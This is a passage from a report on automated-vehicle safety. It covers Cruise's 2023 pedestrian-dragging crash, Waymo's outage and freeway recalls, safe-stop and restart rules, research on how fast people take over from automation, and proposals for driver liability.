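| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
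| 0.25 seconds before | The taxi's system commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the system records a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip switches the system to a degraded mode, which slows the taxi |
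| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Had her body not made a wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

The taxi was trying to reach a safe stop. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise completed for NHTSA, the company explained that its cars would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay still after others, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The system mistook this collision for a side impact and started to pull over. That would have been reasonable after a scrape between two cars, when leaving the lane protects everybody.

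Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a second computer running the same software would probably have made the same mistake. The sensors were not the main weakness either, because a side camera recorded the woman's lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not identify them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

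Koopman argues that the system should have needed permission from the remote staff before it moved the taxi again. The system had been tracking a pedestrian, had lost track of her beside a vehicle that had just hit her, and had then struck something itself. The taxi started again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, but the staff needed several seconds to connect and understand the scene, so they could act as a safeguard only if the taxi waited for them.

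The company-commissioned reports are good evidence on timing but weaker on what Cruise should have done differently. Both exclude safety engineering from their scope, and Quinn Emanuel stresses that the crash would not have happened but for the Nissan. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". The taxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Exponent calculated that immediate braking could have avoided contact even after the Nissan threw her back into the lane. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', although General Motors is also a client of the firm.

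California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, by Cruise's later account, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA described the hazard in general terms, saying that moving a vehicle after a crash can worsen an injury or cause another crash. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have stayed still.

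Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, there would have been about three to 27 such collisions over the 270 million miles that Waymo has driven. The estimate is Cruise's own and applies only to its software, but it suggests that makers cannot dismiss a rare error in a stopping manoeuvre once fleets are large.

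A car that never moves after a collision will sometimes sit across a fast lane in the dark with passengers inside. The designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of moving when the car should have stayed still, which seems worse after any impact that might involve a person.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributed this to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes send remote staff requests to confirm what they detect. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and the cars waited.

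Waymo's explanation, if correct, describes a weakness of the whole fleet. Waiting for an answer at a confusing junction is cautious for a single car, but dozens of cars waiting at once can block an ambulance. A company that staffs its remote team for a few independent faults at a time will have too few people when one event affects every car in the city. The same event may also disrupt the mobile network connecting the cars to the staff. Kröger and Brettin, who confine their analysis to private cars, note that fleets raise further problems, such as whether a shoulder has room for several stopped vehicles.

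California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced tighter rules on 28 April. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials may also send an electronic request for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The second rule treats a stationary car as a possible hazard to other people. A definition of safe stopping based only on the car's own risk of a crash would miss that hazard. A car that has stopped to wait for help may have trouble complying with the request.

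### The freeway closures behind California's 2026 ban

Waymo's cars had a different problem on freeways, where they kept going into areas they should not have entered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of the first incidents. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard.

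In May, police chased a couple's taxi through a construction zone. Elliot Slade, one of the passengers, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the highway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

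The remedy did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident that month, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from driverless freeway operation and testing in California, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities, though it continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

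On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was not yet finished. The other concerned police hand signals and came after a collision in which a Waymo had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

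A car needs to recognise that something is wrong before it can begin a stopping manoeuvre. Waymo's cars may have had excellent backup brakes and a good plan for reaching the shoulder, but in the construction zones nothing triggered the plan. A flood in April exposed a related weakness when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. Waymo has not explained why, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so engineers have an obvious reason to make a system less likely to do so.

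Slade's ride is the other camps' best reply to this view. He noticed the signs and lights, and a driver who saw them could have braked. But Slade was watching the road, which a Level 3 fallback user need not do. If the system does not detect the closure, it issues no takeover request, and a user absorbed in a film would not learn of the closure until the car reached the cones. The episode therefore supports having a driver who watches throughout, but only weakly supports having one on standby.

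### What "safely parked" should mean

The model act defines a safe stop about as loosely as J3016 does. The term covers any state into which a user or a system may bring the vehicle to make a crash less likely once the trip "cannot or should not be continued". The Uniform Law Commission defended this in its comment, explaining that the usual example is a vehicle on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, but that "circumstances may demand more or less". The looseness is sensible because the statute has to cover both a snapped axle and a light snowfall.

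The act is stricter about where a trip ends, because its drafters generally do not count a freeway shoulder as a destination.

The two provisions fit together less well on who needs a driving licence. Under the act, nobody aboard needs one for a "completely automated trip", which is one that the system drives from departure to arrival and for which it can reach a safe stop without human help. The act does not specify how good that stop must be, so a company could argue that a system that can only halt in its lane in an emergency qualifies to carry people who cannot drive. Smith proposes that every vehicle should be expected to stop outside the lanes of moving traffic, which would close most of this gap.

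Kröger and Brettin stress that the stopped condition need not be safe and may simply be the least dangerous one available. They cite earlier work that judges stops by considering together how often the system makes them, how risky the position is and how reliably somebody resolves the situation afterwards. A shoulder that is fairly safe for ten minutes may not be safe for three hours, or once fog thickens. One car left for an hour has the same exposure to passing traffic as six cars left in the same place for ten minutes each. A company can therefore reduce the danger by stopping less often, choosing better places or collecting its cars sooner.

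Driverless trucks raise a further problem because no one is in the cab to put out warning triangles after a breakdown, as a truck driver would. The federal trucking regulator has allowed carriers to use warning beacons mounted on the cab when such trucks stop on a highway shoulder, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Todd Spencer, the president of a truckers' association, objected that the government was relaxing safety standards for an industry that resists transparency. Road tests could show whether a beacon on the cab warns approaching drivers as early as triangles placed well behind the trailer. The answer will matter because Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to have 30,000 of them on American highways by 2030.

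Kröger and Brettin also suggest a stricter rule. If stopping at some point on a route would leave the vehicle in unacceptable danger, the system should perhaps not drive there, even if it can drive there well. A long bridge with no shoulder would then fall outside the operating conditions unless the car could be relied on to reach the far side. The rule follows from the view that the vehicle must always be able to park itself, since without it the vehicle could drive in places where it has nowhere safe to stop. It is a demanding rule, and would exclude some of the roads where a company would most like to operate.

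### Who may restart a parked vehicle

Most rules on stopping manoeuvres say little about what happens once the car is stationary. Kröger and Brettin found this gap in European, German, Swiss and American requirements alike. The rules that do exist differ:

- The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles allows a car to leave its safe stop once the system's own checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone.
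- ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, always requires a human to interact with the system before the car resumes its trip.
- In Germany the car proposes a manoeuvre, and a remote supervisor checks it and accepts it or chooses another.
- In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car by itself, only a driver at the scene may drive it away.

The EU wording could be read to let a car restart based on its own checks. The reason for requiring a human is clearest when the fault lies in the system that would do the checking, because a system that has misread its surroundings may misread them again and report that all is well. Restarting may also require judgement when nothing is faulty. If heavy rain stops a car on a motorway shoulder and then ends, the car is back within its operating conditions, but pulling out from a standstill into fast traffic may be riskier than staying where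 it is.

The remote operator's task is also hard. The operator must find out why the car stopped, judge whether the cause is gone, look after the passengers, and decide whether the car should return to traffic, drive slowly to an exit or stay where it is. Much of the information comes from the stopped car, whose sensors may have caused the stop. The operator may also be responsible for several cars and may have had nothing to do for hours. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors, and they point out the paradox of automating driving to remove human error and then relying on a human when the automation has trouble.

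Their evidence is structured expert opinion. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they took five causes of a stop and traced each to its possible outcomes through a series of yes-or-no questions. The method gives no probabilities, but it did reveal cases in which the car would have kept driving against the traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for, and cases in which the operator had to choose between leaving a car in unacceptable danger and moving it at unacceptable risk.

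Reimer put the general point bluntly to Sataua: "It is not autonomous driving." People outside the car are still part of the safety arrangements. Defenders of the view can answer that a helper usually has minutes to respond to a stationary car, whereas a standby driver has seconds to respond to a takeover request. That is a real advantage when the car stops on a shoulder, but a much smaller one in the middle lane of a motorway, where Kröger and Brettin want the operator to treat the stop as urgent.

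A rule about restarting would not necessarily have prevented the dragging in San Francisco either. Cruise's design treated the taxi's first halt as a pause on the way to a safe stop, so a rule requiring the car to ask someone before leaving a safe stop might not have applied. To cover such a case, the rule would have to apply to any standstill after a collision, however the software classifies it.

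The need for a human is a practical problem for owners of private cars, one that taxi companies largely avoid. Cruise had contractors in San Francisco who could go out to a disabled car. A family car that parks itself on a shoulder needs a trained person and a data connection to be available at any hour, for as long as the car remains in use. Kröger and Brettin hope that systems will eventually be able to check themselves and leave a safe stop without help. Until then, if a maker closes its control centre, a blind owner could be left with a car that can still stop safely but that nobody is available to restart.

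## Whether a person can take over in time

Supporters of Level 3 expect a person who has been reading or answering messages to take the wheel safely, given enough notice. Critics, including those who want every vehicle to be able to park itself, expect too many people to respond late, or respond promptly but then drive badly. Researchers have tested both expectations on thousands of volunteers, mostly in driving simulators.

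### What a takeover experiment measures

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, often distracted by a phone, a film or a game, while the automation drives. The researchers then stage an event that the automation cannot handle, such as a crashed car in the lane ahead, and usually sound a takeover request. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would hit the obstacle or leave its operating conditions.

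Researchers record when a volunteer looks back at the road, puts their hands on the wheel, and first steers or brakes. Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the event that calls for a takeover if there is no request, to the first steering or braking input. Many teams count an input once the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10 percent of its travel, but the thresholds vary.

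A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and steers after three, but may take over less safely. Researchers therefore also measure the driving that follows, including how sharply the car swerves, how much it wanders in its lane and how close it comes to a collision.

### The average takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

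Much of that range comes from how the experiments were set up. In one experiment, people who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the request started a 60-second countdown, and people took nearly 20 seconds. They were probably no less able to take over quickly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish that ability from the motivation to use it, and argue that people with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. The mean of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how urgent the experimenters made the takeover.

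Comparisons within the same experiment give better evidence of what slows people down:

| What differs | Added to mean takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger time budget instead of a smaller one | 1.35 s | No |
| A device in the hand | 1.33 s | No |
| A first takeover instead of a second | 1.00 s | No |
| No warning | 0.58 s | No |
| A visual task without a hand-held device | 0.29 s | No |
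| A warning by sight alone, without sound or vibration | 1.41 s | Yes |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s | Yes |

Holding a device delays a takeover so much because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the warning. A phone, which the car cannot shut off under Regulation 157, is therefore likely to cause more delay than the car's own screens. Zhang and colleagues would forbid hand-held devices wherever a takeover might be urgent.

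A buyer's first takeover is likely to be slower than the published averages, because many of the people tested had practice. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. A commuter whose first real request comes after three uneventful months has had no such practice. Age made no consistent difference, even between people in their twenties and people around 70.

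There is little evidence on fatigue. Few researchers recorded how drowsy their participants were, so Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis. Shutting one's eyes in a laboratory also differs from having been asleep for 20 minutes on a commute. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and also judged the evidence on fatigue insufficient. They found better evidence on alcohol, which slows the takeover and makes the car wander more afterwards.

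### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A rule that suits the average driver can fail badly, because the drivers who crash are those who respond unusually late. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from responses slower than 99.999 percent of others. A fleet that issued a million takeover requests a day would get about ten such responses.

The published averages cannot show how many people would miss a deadline. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds is the spread among the 520 averages, and individual drivers may vary more or less than that. Even if it did apply to individuals, the share who would miss the deadline would depend on the shape of the distribution. The table compares a symmetrical bell curve with a lognormal curve, using an assumed mean of 2.72 seconds and standard deviation of 1.45 seconds for individual drivers. The lognormal curve has a long tail of slow responses,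 as human response times usually do.

| Time after the request | Still not in control, bell curve | Still not in control, lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 1 in 630 | 1 in 62 |
| 10 seconds | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 460 |

The two curves have the same mean and standard deviation, yet at ten seconds they differ by a factor of more than 8,000. Neither column is a forecast, because some slow responses come from people who knew they had plenty of time, and neither curve covers people who are asleep. Hua and colleagues cite a study that put the rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving at 3.38 percent. If users were asleep for anything like that share of requests, sleepers would far outnumber people who were merely slow.

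Mean takeover times from experiments also tend to exclude the worst cases, because a participant who never reacts has no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the mean too low.

### Slower and rougher after one minute

A person may take the wheel in time and still not be ready to drive. Louw, Merat and Jamson, in *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving* (2015), looked for this effect after just one minute of automation. Sixteen people aged 19 to 26 sat at a desktop simulator and followed another vehicle in the middle lane of a motorway at 67 mph. For the next minute they drove by hand, watched the road while the automation drove, or read aloud from an iPad while it drove. The vehicle in front then changed lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. At the same moment the automation switched off with a beep, and the participants had to change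 lane to avoid a crash.

Nobody crashed, but people who had been using automation started to steer later and swerved harder than people who had been driving by hand. This was true whether they had watched the road throughout or had been reading. The researchers concluded that the most important factor was whether the person had been physically controlling the car.

The participants were few and young, and each completed 13 trials, so they must soon have come to expect a stranded vehicle. The researchers think this repetition led them to underestimate the effect of inattention. The result raises a concern about Level 2 as well as Level 3, since it suggests that watching the road preserves only part of a driver's readiness.

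Other studies suggest that drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to touch the wheel. Hua and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator experiment in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. They also cite work suggesting that switching back from another task can make driving less stable for up to five minutes.

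### Failures without a warning

Most experiments include a takeover request, but an automated driving system may be unable to issue one if its computer fails. Researchers call a drop-out without warning a silent failure.

McDonald and colleagues tested 64 people aged 19 to 65 who had never driven an automated car. Their simulated car travelled at 65 mph in a three-vehicle platoon, one second behind the vehicle in front. After five miles, the vehicle in front either braked or changed lane to reveal a stalled car. Half the participants saw and heard a takeover request, and the other half received no signal. Each person drove four times, with a gentler and a more urgent version of each event. The stalled car was 5 seconds away in the urgent version and 10 seconds away in the gentler one.

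Of the 256 drives, 11 ended in a crash. Eight of those crashes involved the stalled car, about 6 percent of the drives with that event. Typical takeover times were longer without a warning in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers left the crashes out of this analysis, so it compares only drivers who avoided a crash. They had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they describe the results as a "best case scenario" for silent failures.

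In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019) exposed thirty drivers in a simulator to repeated silent failures of the automation. In one drive they only watched the road and read words on overhead signs, and in the other they also looked away to search for shapes on a screen near the gear lever. Every driver eventually noticed the failures, but those using the screen took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, report that the drivers' eyes also moved more erratically after a failure if they had been using the screen, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

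Together, the two experiments suggest that a missing warning does much more harm to somebody who is looking away, as Level 3 permits, than to somebody who is watching. The crashes after late drop-outs from Tesla's Autopilot suggest the same, though those drivers were supposed to be watching. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that when automated steering failed, how long drivers took to respond and how they then corrected the steering depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally occupied they were.

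### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why taking over is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) applies this argument to cars and notes that taking over is a main part of what is left. An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine work does. But the operator's skill came from the routine work that the machine now does. Until a takeover is needed, the operator has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly.

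Making the system more reliable does not remove the difficulty. If it fails less often, the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, and so is less prepared for each failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

There is good evidence that the more of a job automation does, the worse people perform when it fails. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, not confined to driving, that found this. Complacency is also easy to find among owners of current cars. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) quotes Guy Mangiamele, who runs a firm that tests car technology, on a system that might drive 500 or 1,000 miles before getting something wrong. The article also mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car with saving a pedestrian.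 The car may well have done so, but a driver who relies on the system because she cannot see well at night is poorly placed to take over from it then.

The evidence that drivers lose skill is weaker. Hua and colleagues expect people who seldom drive by hand to become slower in unexpected takeovers, and recommend regular manual driving. A commuter who uses automation only in motorway jams still drives through town every day, so she should lose little skill. Bainbridge's point about skill would apply more strongly to a Level 3 system that handled nearly every journey, whereas the loss of attention appears within minutes on any road.

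Airlines deal with the same problem partly through training. Merat and Louw observe that aviation has put far more resources into training and procedures for these handovers than road transport has. An ordinary driving test does not cover takeovers.

### Takeovers on real roads

The Dutch driving-test authority, the CBR, would have to define competence in a Level 3 driver before it could test for it. For *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (2025), Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight of the CBR's senior assessors into real traffic jams in November 2024. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road. The car was meant to seem to drive itself, but a hidden professional driver controlled it. The experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and the assessors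 took over another 43 times without a request.

The assessors kept scanning the traffic while the system was on and often acted before it prompted them to. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that safe use of such a system takes active monitoring, which blurs the line between Level 2 and Level 3. That conclusion seems too strong, because the researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system and to think aloud as they did so. The experiment shows how careful experts supervise a car when asked to, but it gives little evidence of how a commuter watching a film would respond.

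Earlier on-road studies summarised by Bazilinskyy and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether a person can take over in time. People took over faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. However, drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal manual driving, and some people were confused about which mode the car was in after a Level 3 system handed over control.

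Evidence from Level 3 cars in ordinary use is scarce. According to Hua and colleagues, US crash data up to 13 June 2025 included no crash involving a Level 3 system like those from Mercedes-Benz or BMW. This is only mildly reassuring, because just one such system was on sale in the country, and it was available in only two states and worked only in slow traffic. Hua and colleagues also note that researchers lack data on how people perform in the high-speed lane changes that Regulation 157 now allows.

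### What driver monitoring can establish

Carmakers try to reduce the risk of a late takeover by checking that the person could respond. Hua and colleagues describe how the three production systems do this. Honda uses a camera to check that the driver is present. Mercedes-Benz uses one to follow the driver's head and both eyes. BMW combines a camera that looks for signs of tiredness with sensors in the steering wheel and pedals.

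*The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of readiness as the probability that a person will intervene successfully, which no sensor can observe directly. The paper divides readiness into physical readiness, such as where the head, hands and feet are, and mental readiness, meaning whether the person has enough attention free to understand the scene. A camera is well suited to assessing physical readiness, but it must rely on clues such as gaze to assess mental readiness.

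Their experiment tested whether a mental task affects how well people take over when they are already watching the road. In the University of Leeds's full-motion simulator, 37 people used a hands-off Level 2 system twice, once while only watching the road and once while also doing a memory task that needed neither eyes nor hands. The vehicle in front then braked, leaving 3 or 5 seconds to a collision. The memory task had no consistent effect on how quickly or how well people took over. With less time, people responded faster but steered more erratically. As in McDonald's experiment, the analysis left out the collisions.

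That is encouraging for driver monitoring, because the mental distraction, which the camera could not have seen, made little difference. This result may not hold for harder situations. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that braking behind a slowing car is so well practised that it needs little thought, whereas changing lanes or spotting an unusual hazard may need more. Mole and colleagues did find that mental load had an effect when the steering failed.

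Monitoring therefore seems better at identifying people who cannot take over in time than at confirming that someone can. It can detect an empty seat or closed eyes with some confidence, but it cannot show that a person looking ahead will steer well, since Louw's participants who had watched the road were also slow and rough. Detecting sleeping or absent people is still valuable, because they account for many of the slowest responses, which an average does not show.

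### Seven seconds, ten seconds or longer

The best defence of Level 3 is consistent with most of these findings. The ten seconds that Regulation 157 guarantees before a normal stopping manoeuvre is nearly four times the mean takeover time, and monitoring can detect many of the people who would need longer. The system also keeps driving in the meantime. In many of the experiments, a volunteer who does nothing hits an obstacle when the time budget runs out, whereas a car that follows the regulation would usually stop. The law can therefore allow for some people being late, provided that the stop is reasonably safe.

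This defence covers a working system that can handle the next ten seconds of traffic, but not silent failures. It also does not help a person who responds too soon. Somebody who drops a phone and steers after three seconds ends the system's control then, perhaps well before they have understood the traffic, and loses the remaining seven seconds. Longer notice would help such a person only if they used it to look around first. Hua and colleagues recommend an earlier, gentler alert before the request to take over, which might encourage people to do so.

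Reviewers have not settled on a safe figure:

- Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 11 studies that considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and a 2017 review of 17 studies that thought ten seconds adequate.
- Hua and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found seven seconds adequate even for people doing something else, and a 2025 study that found ten adequate for a simple road blockage.
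- They also cite a 2017 study that doubted whether ten was enough after reading or using a tablet, and suggest 12 to 15 seconds or more for demanding situations.

Hua and colleagues conclude that no takeover time is universally accepted, but they recommend at least ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot establish what time budget is safe.

Goodridge and colleagues cite two analyses in which takeover time rose by 0.27 and 0.33 seconds for every additional second of notice. On those figures, extending the notice from seven seconds to ten would make the average person take over about one second later but leave about two more seconds to spare, which is a good reason to prefer ten. Each further second should help distracted people in the same way, but no realistic extension would wake somebody who has slept through the alarm.

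A fixed time limit is easier to defend as a rule for when the car should stop waiting than as a rule for when a person should be ready to drive. If ten seconds is too short for someone, little is lost when the car then stops carefully. But a law that makes the person responsible once the notice period ends, as Britain's does, leaves them to bear the consequences if the limit is too short. The experiments show that a few people will still be reaching for the wheel at that point, and many who have already taken it will not yet be driving normally.

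## Who answers for danger the system created before it let go

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) under an automated driving system when a blockage comes into range 60 metres ahead. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 900 ÷ 16, or about 56 metres, to stop. If the system brakes at once, the car stops with nearly 4 metres to spare.

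If the system instead gives up control and leaves the commuter in the driver's seat to do the braking, the car travels 30 metres in each second before she brakes.

| Delay before braking | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at the blockage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 m | Stops about 4 m short |
| 0.5 seconds | 45 m | 13 m/s (30 mph) |
| 1 second | 30 m | 20 m/s (46 mph) |
| 2 seconds | 0 m | 30 m/s (67 mph) |

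At this speed the car covers the spare 4 metres in an eighth of a second, and nobody responds to an alarm that fast. Even a half-second response would be faster than the quickest average in the takeover experiments. The handover therefore turns a crash that the system could have avoided into one that no person could avoid by braking. The driver might swerve, but she would have no time to check the next lane.

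The danger can also begin before the handover. Suppose the blockage was in plain view from 200 metres away, but the system recognised it only at 40 metres. If the system brakes immediately, the car hits the blockage at 16 m/s. If it gives up control and the commuter brakes after half a second, the car hits at 22 m/s. The late recognition made the crash unavoidable, and the handover made it worse. If blame falls on whoever had control at impact, the commuter is blamed, even though the system made both mistakes and only the commuter tried to slow the car.

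A working car that complies with Regulation 157 would brake for the blockage and keep control. Cars the regulation doesn't cover might not, and any computer can fail, so the law still needs a rule on who is responsible for danger the system created before it gave up control.

### The imminent-harm rule

Under the model act of 2019, the company remains the driver until a person deliberately ends automated operation. Taken alone, that definition gives an odd result in the worked example. If the commuter freezes, the company is still the driver when the car hits the blockage at 30 m/s. If she brakes after half a second, she cuts the impact speed by more than half, but she becomes the legal driver before the crash because braking is a deliberate act inconsistent with the system's driving.

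Under Bryant Walker Smith's 2017 draft, a person who takes over out of a reasonable fear of imminent harm does not end automated operation, so the company would be the driver in both versions of the crash.

The Uniform Law Commission addresses this only in the official comment to the 2019 act. According to the comment, if a person reasonably ends automated operation to avoid a risk of imminent harm that the system proximately caused, automated operation "may be deemed to continue until the risk is avoided, realized, or enhanced".

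The risk is avoided if the commuter steers round the blockage or stops short of it. From then on she is an ordinary driver, responsible for any mistake she makes a mile later. The risk is realized if the car hits the blockage, and the company then counts as the driver at the moment of impact, even though her foot was on the brake. The rule doesn't seem to cover what happens after that, so it is unclear who counts as the driver if the damaged car then slides into the next lane and hits somebody else.

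She enhances the risk if she makes matters worse, for example by steering away from an empty broken-down van and towards people standing on the shoulder. The company's time as driver can then end before the crash. "Enhanced" is the hardest of the three words to apply because a court has to decide what her action was worse than. Her half-second braking was much better than doing nothing, but the result was much worse than if the system had braked. If the system has already let go, the fairer comparison is with doing nothing, since she could no longer rely on the system to brake. If the system was still driving competently when she seized the wheel, a court would more naturally compare her with the system. The comment does not choose between these baselines.

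"Proximately caused" also narrows the rule. Lawyers use the phrase for a cause close enough to the harm that the law will hold someone responsible for it. The system created a risk by letting go, though it did not put the blockage on the road. If it had been about to brake, the commuter who grabbed the wheel could not easily argue that it had caused the danger, however reasonable her fear. Smith's 2017 wording, which depends on reasonable fear, would seem to protect her. The difference matters because a system that reacts in a tenth of a second can brake later than a passenger finds bearable. A court might still hold that a system that frightens sensible people into grabbing the wheel has caused whatever follows.

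The commission counts this among the "edge cases" that it leaves to the courts, and it has some good reasons. Reasonableness, imminence and proximate cause depend on the facts of each crash, and judges and juries already decide them in ordinary traffic cases. In its introduction to the act, the commission also lists many possible designs, business models and users, and concludes that legislating for one vision of driverless cars would be neither practical nor productive. A precise rule written for a motorway feature might not suit a delivery robot.

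The drawback is that "may be deemed" allows a court to protect the commuter but does not require it to, so she cannot know beforehand whether braking will make her the driver. Her lawyer could point to section 3(c), which requires courts to interpret the state's vehicle code to accommodate automated vehicles in a way that "maintains or improves traffic safety". A reading that penalised people for braking would be unlikely to do that.

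The imminent-harm rule also settles only who the driver was, not who pays for the injuries.

### The computer driver and the grace period

Somebody hit by an ordinary car who sues its driver for negligence has to prove careless driving, but somebody hit by an automated car may have to prove a defect in the product instead. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, William Widen and Philip Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". The injured person could then bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer for the way the car drove, without first finding the fault in its software.

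*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines a computer driver as a computer that controls steering and other aspects of a vehicle's motion on public roads, with or without a human backup. The definition covers driver assistance that steers, which the model act leaves out, so a company could not avoid the duty by relabelling a Level 3 system as Level 2.

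The standard comes from ordinary negligence law. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) sets out a proposed statute, with explanatory notes for legislators, under which the computer would have to take at least the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the model is a reasonable driver, not an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

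A good safety record would not excuse a particular mistake either. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone that way would be liable, and they think the manufacturer should be too, even though the fleet has saved many lives.

In July 2023, Koopman asked a House of Representatives subcommittee for a federal law that would impose an explicit duty of care on manufacturers and leave state courts to apply it (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Product liability would then be a last resort, rather than the only recourse, for someone hit by a car that ran a red light.

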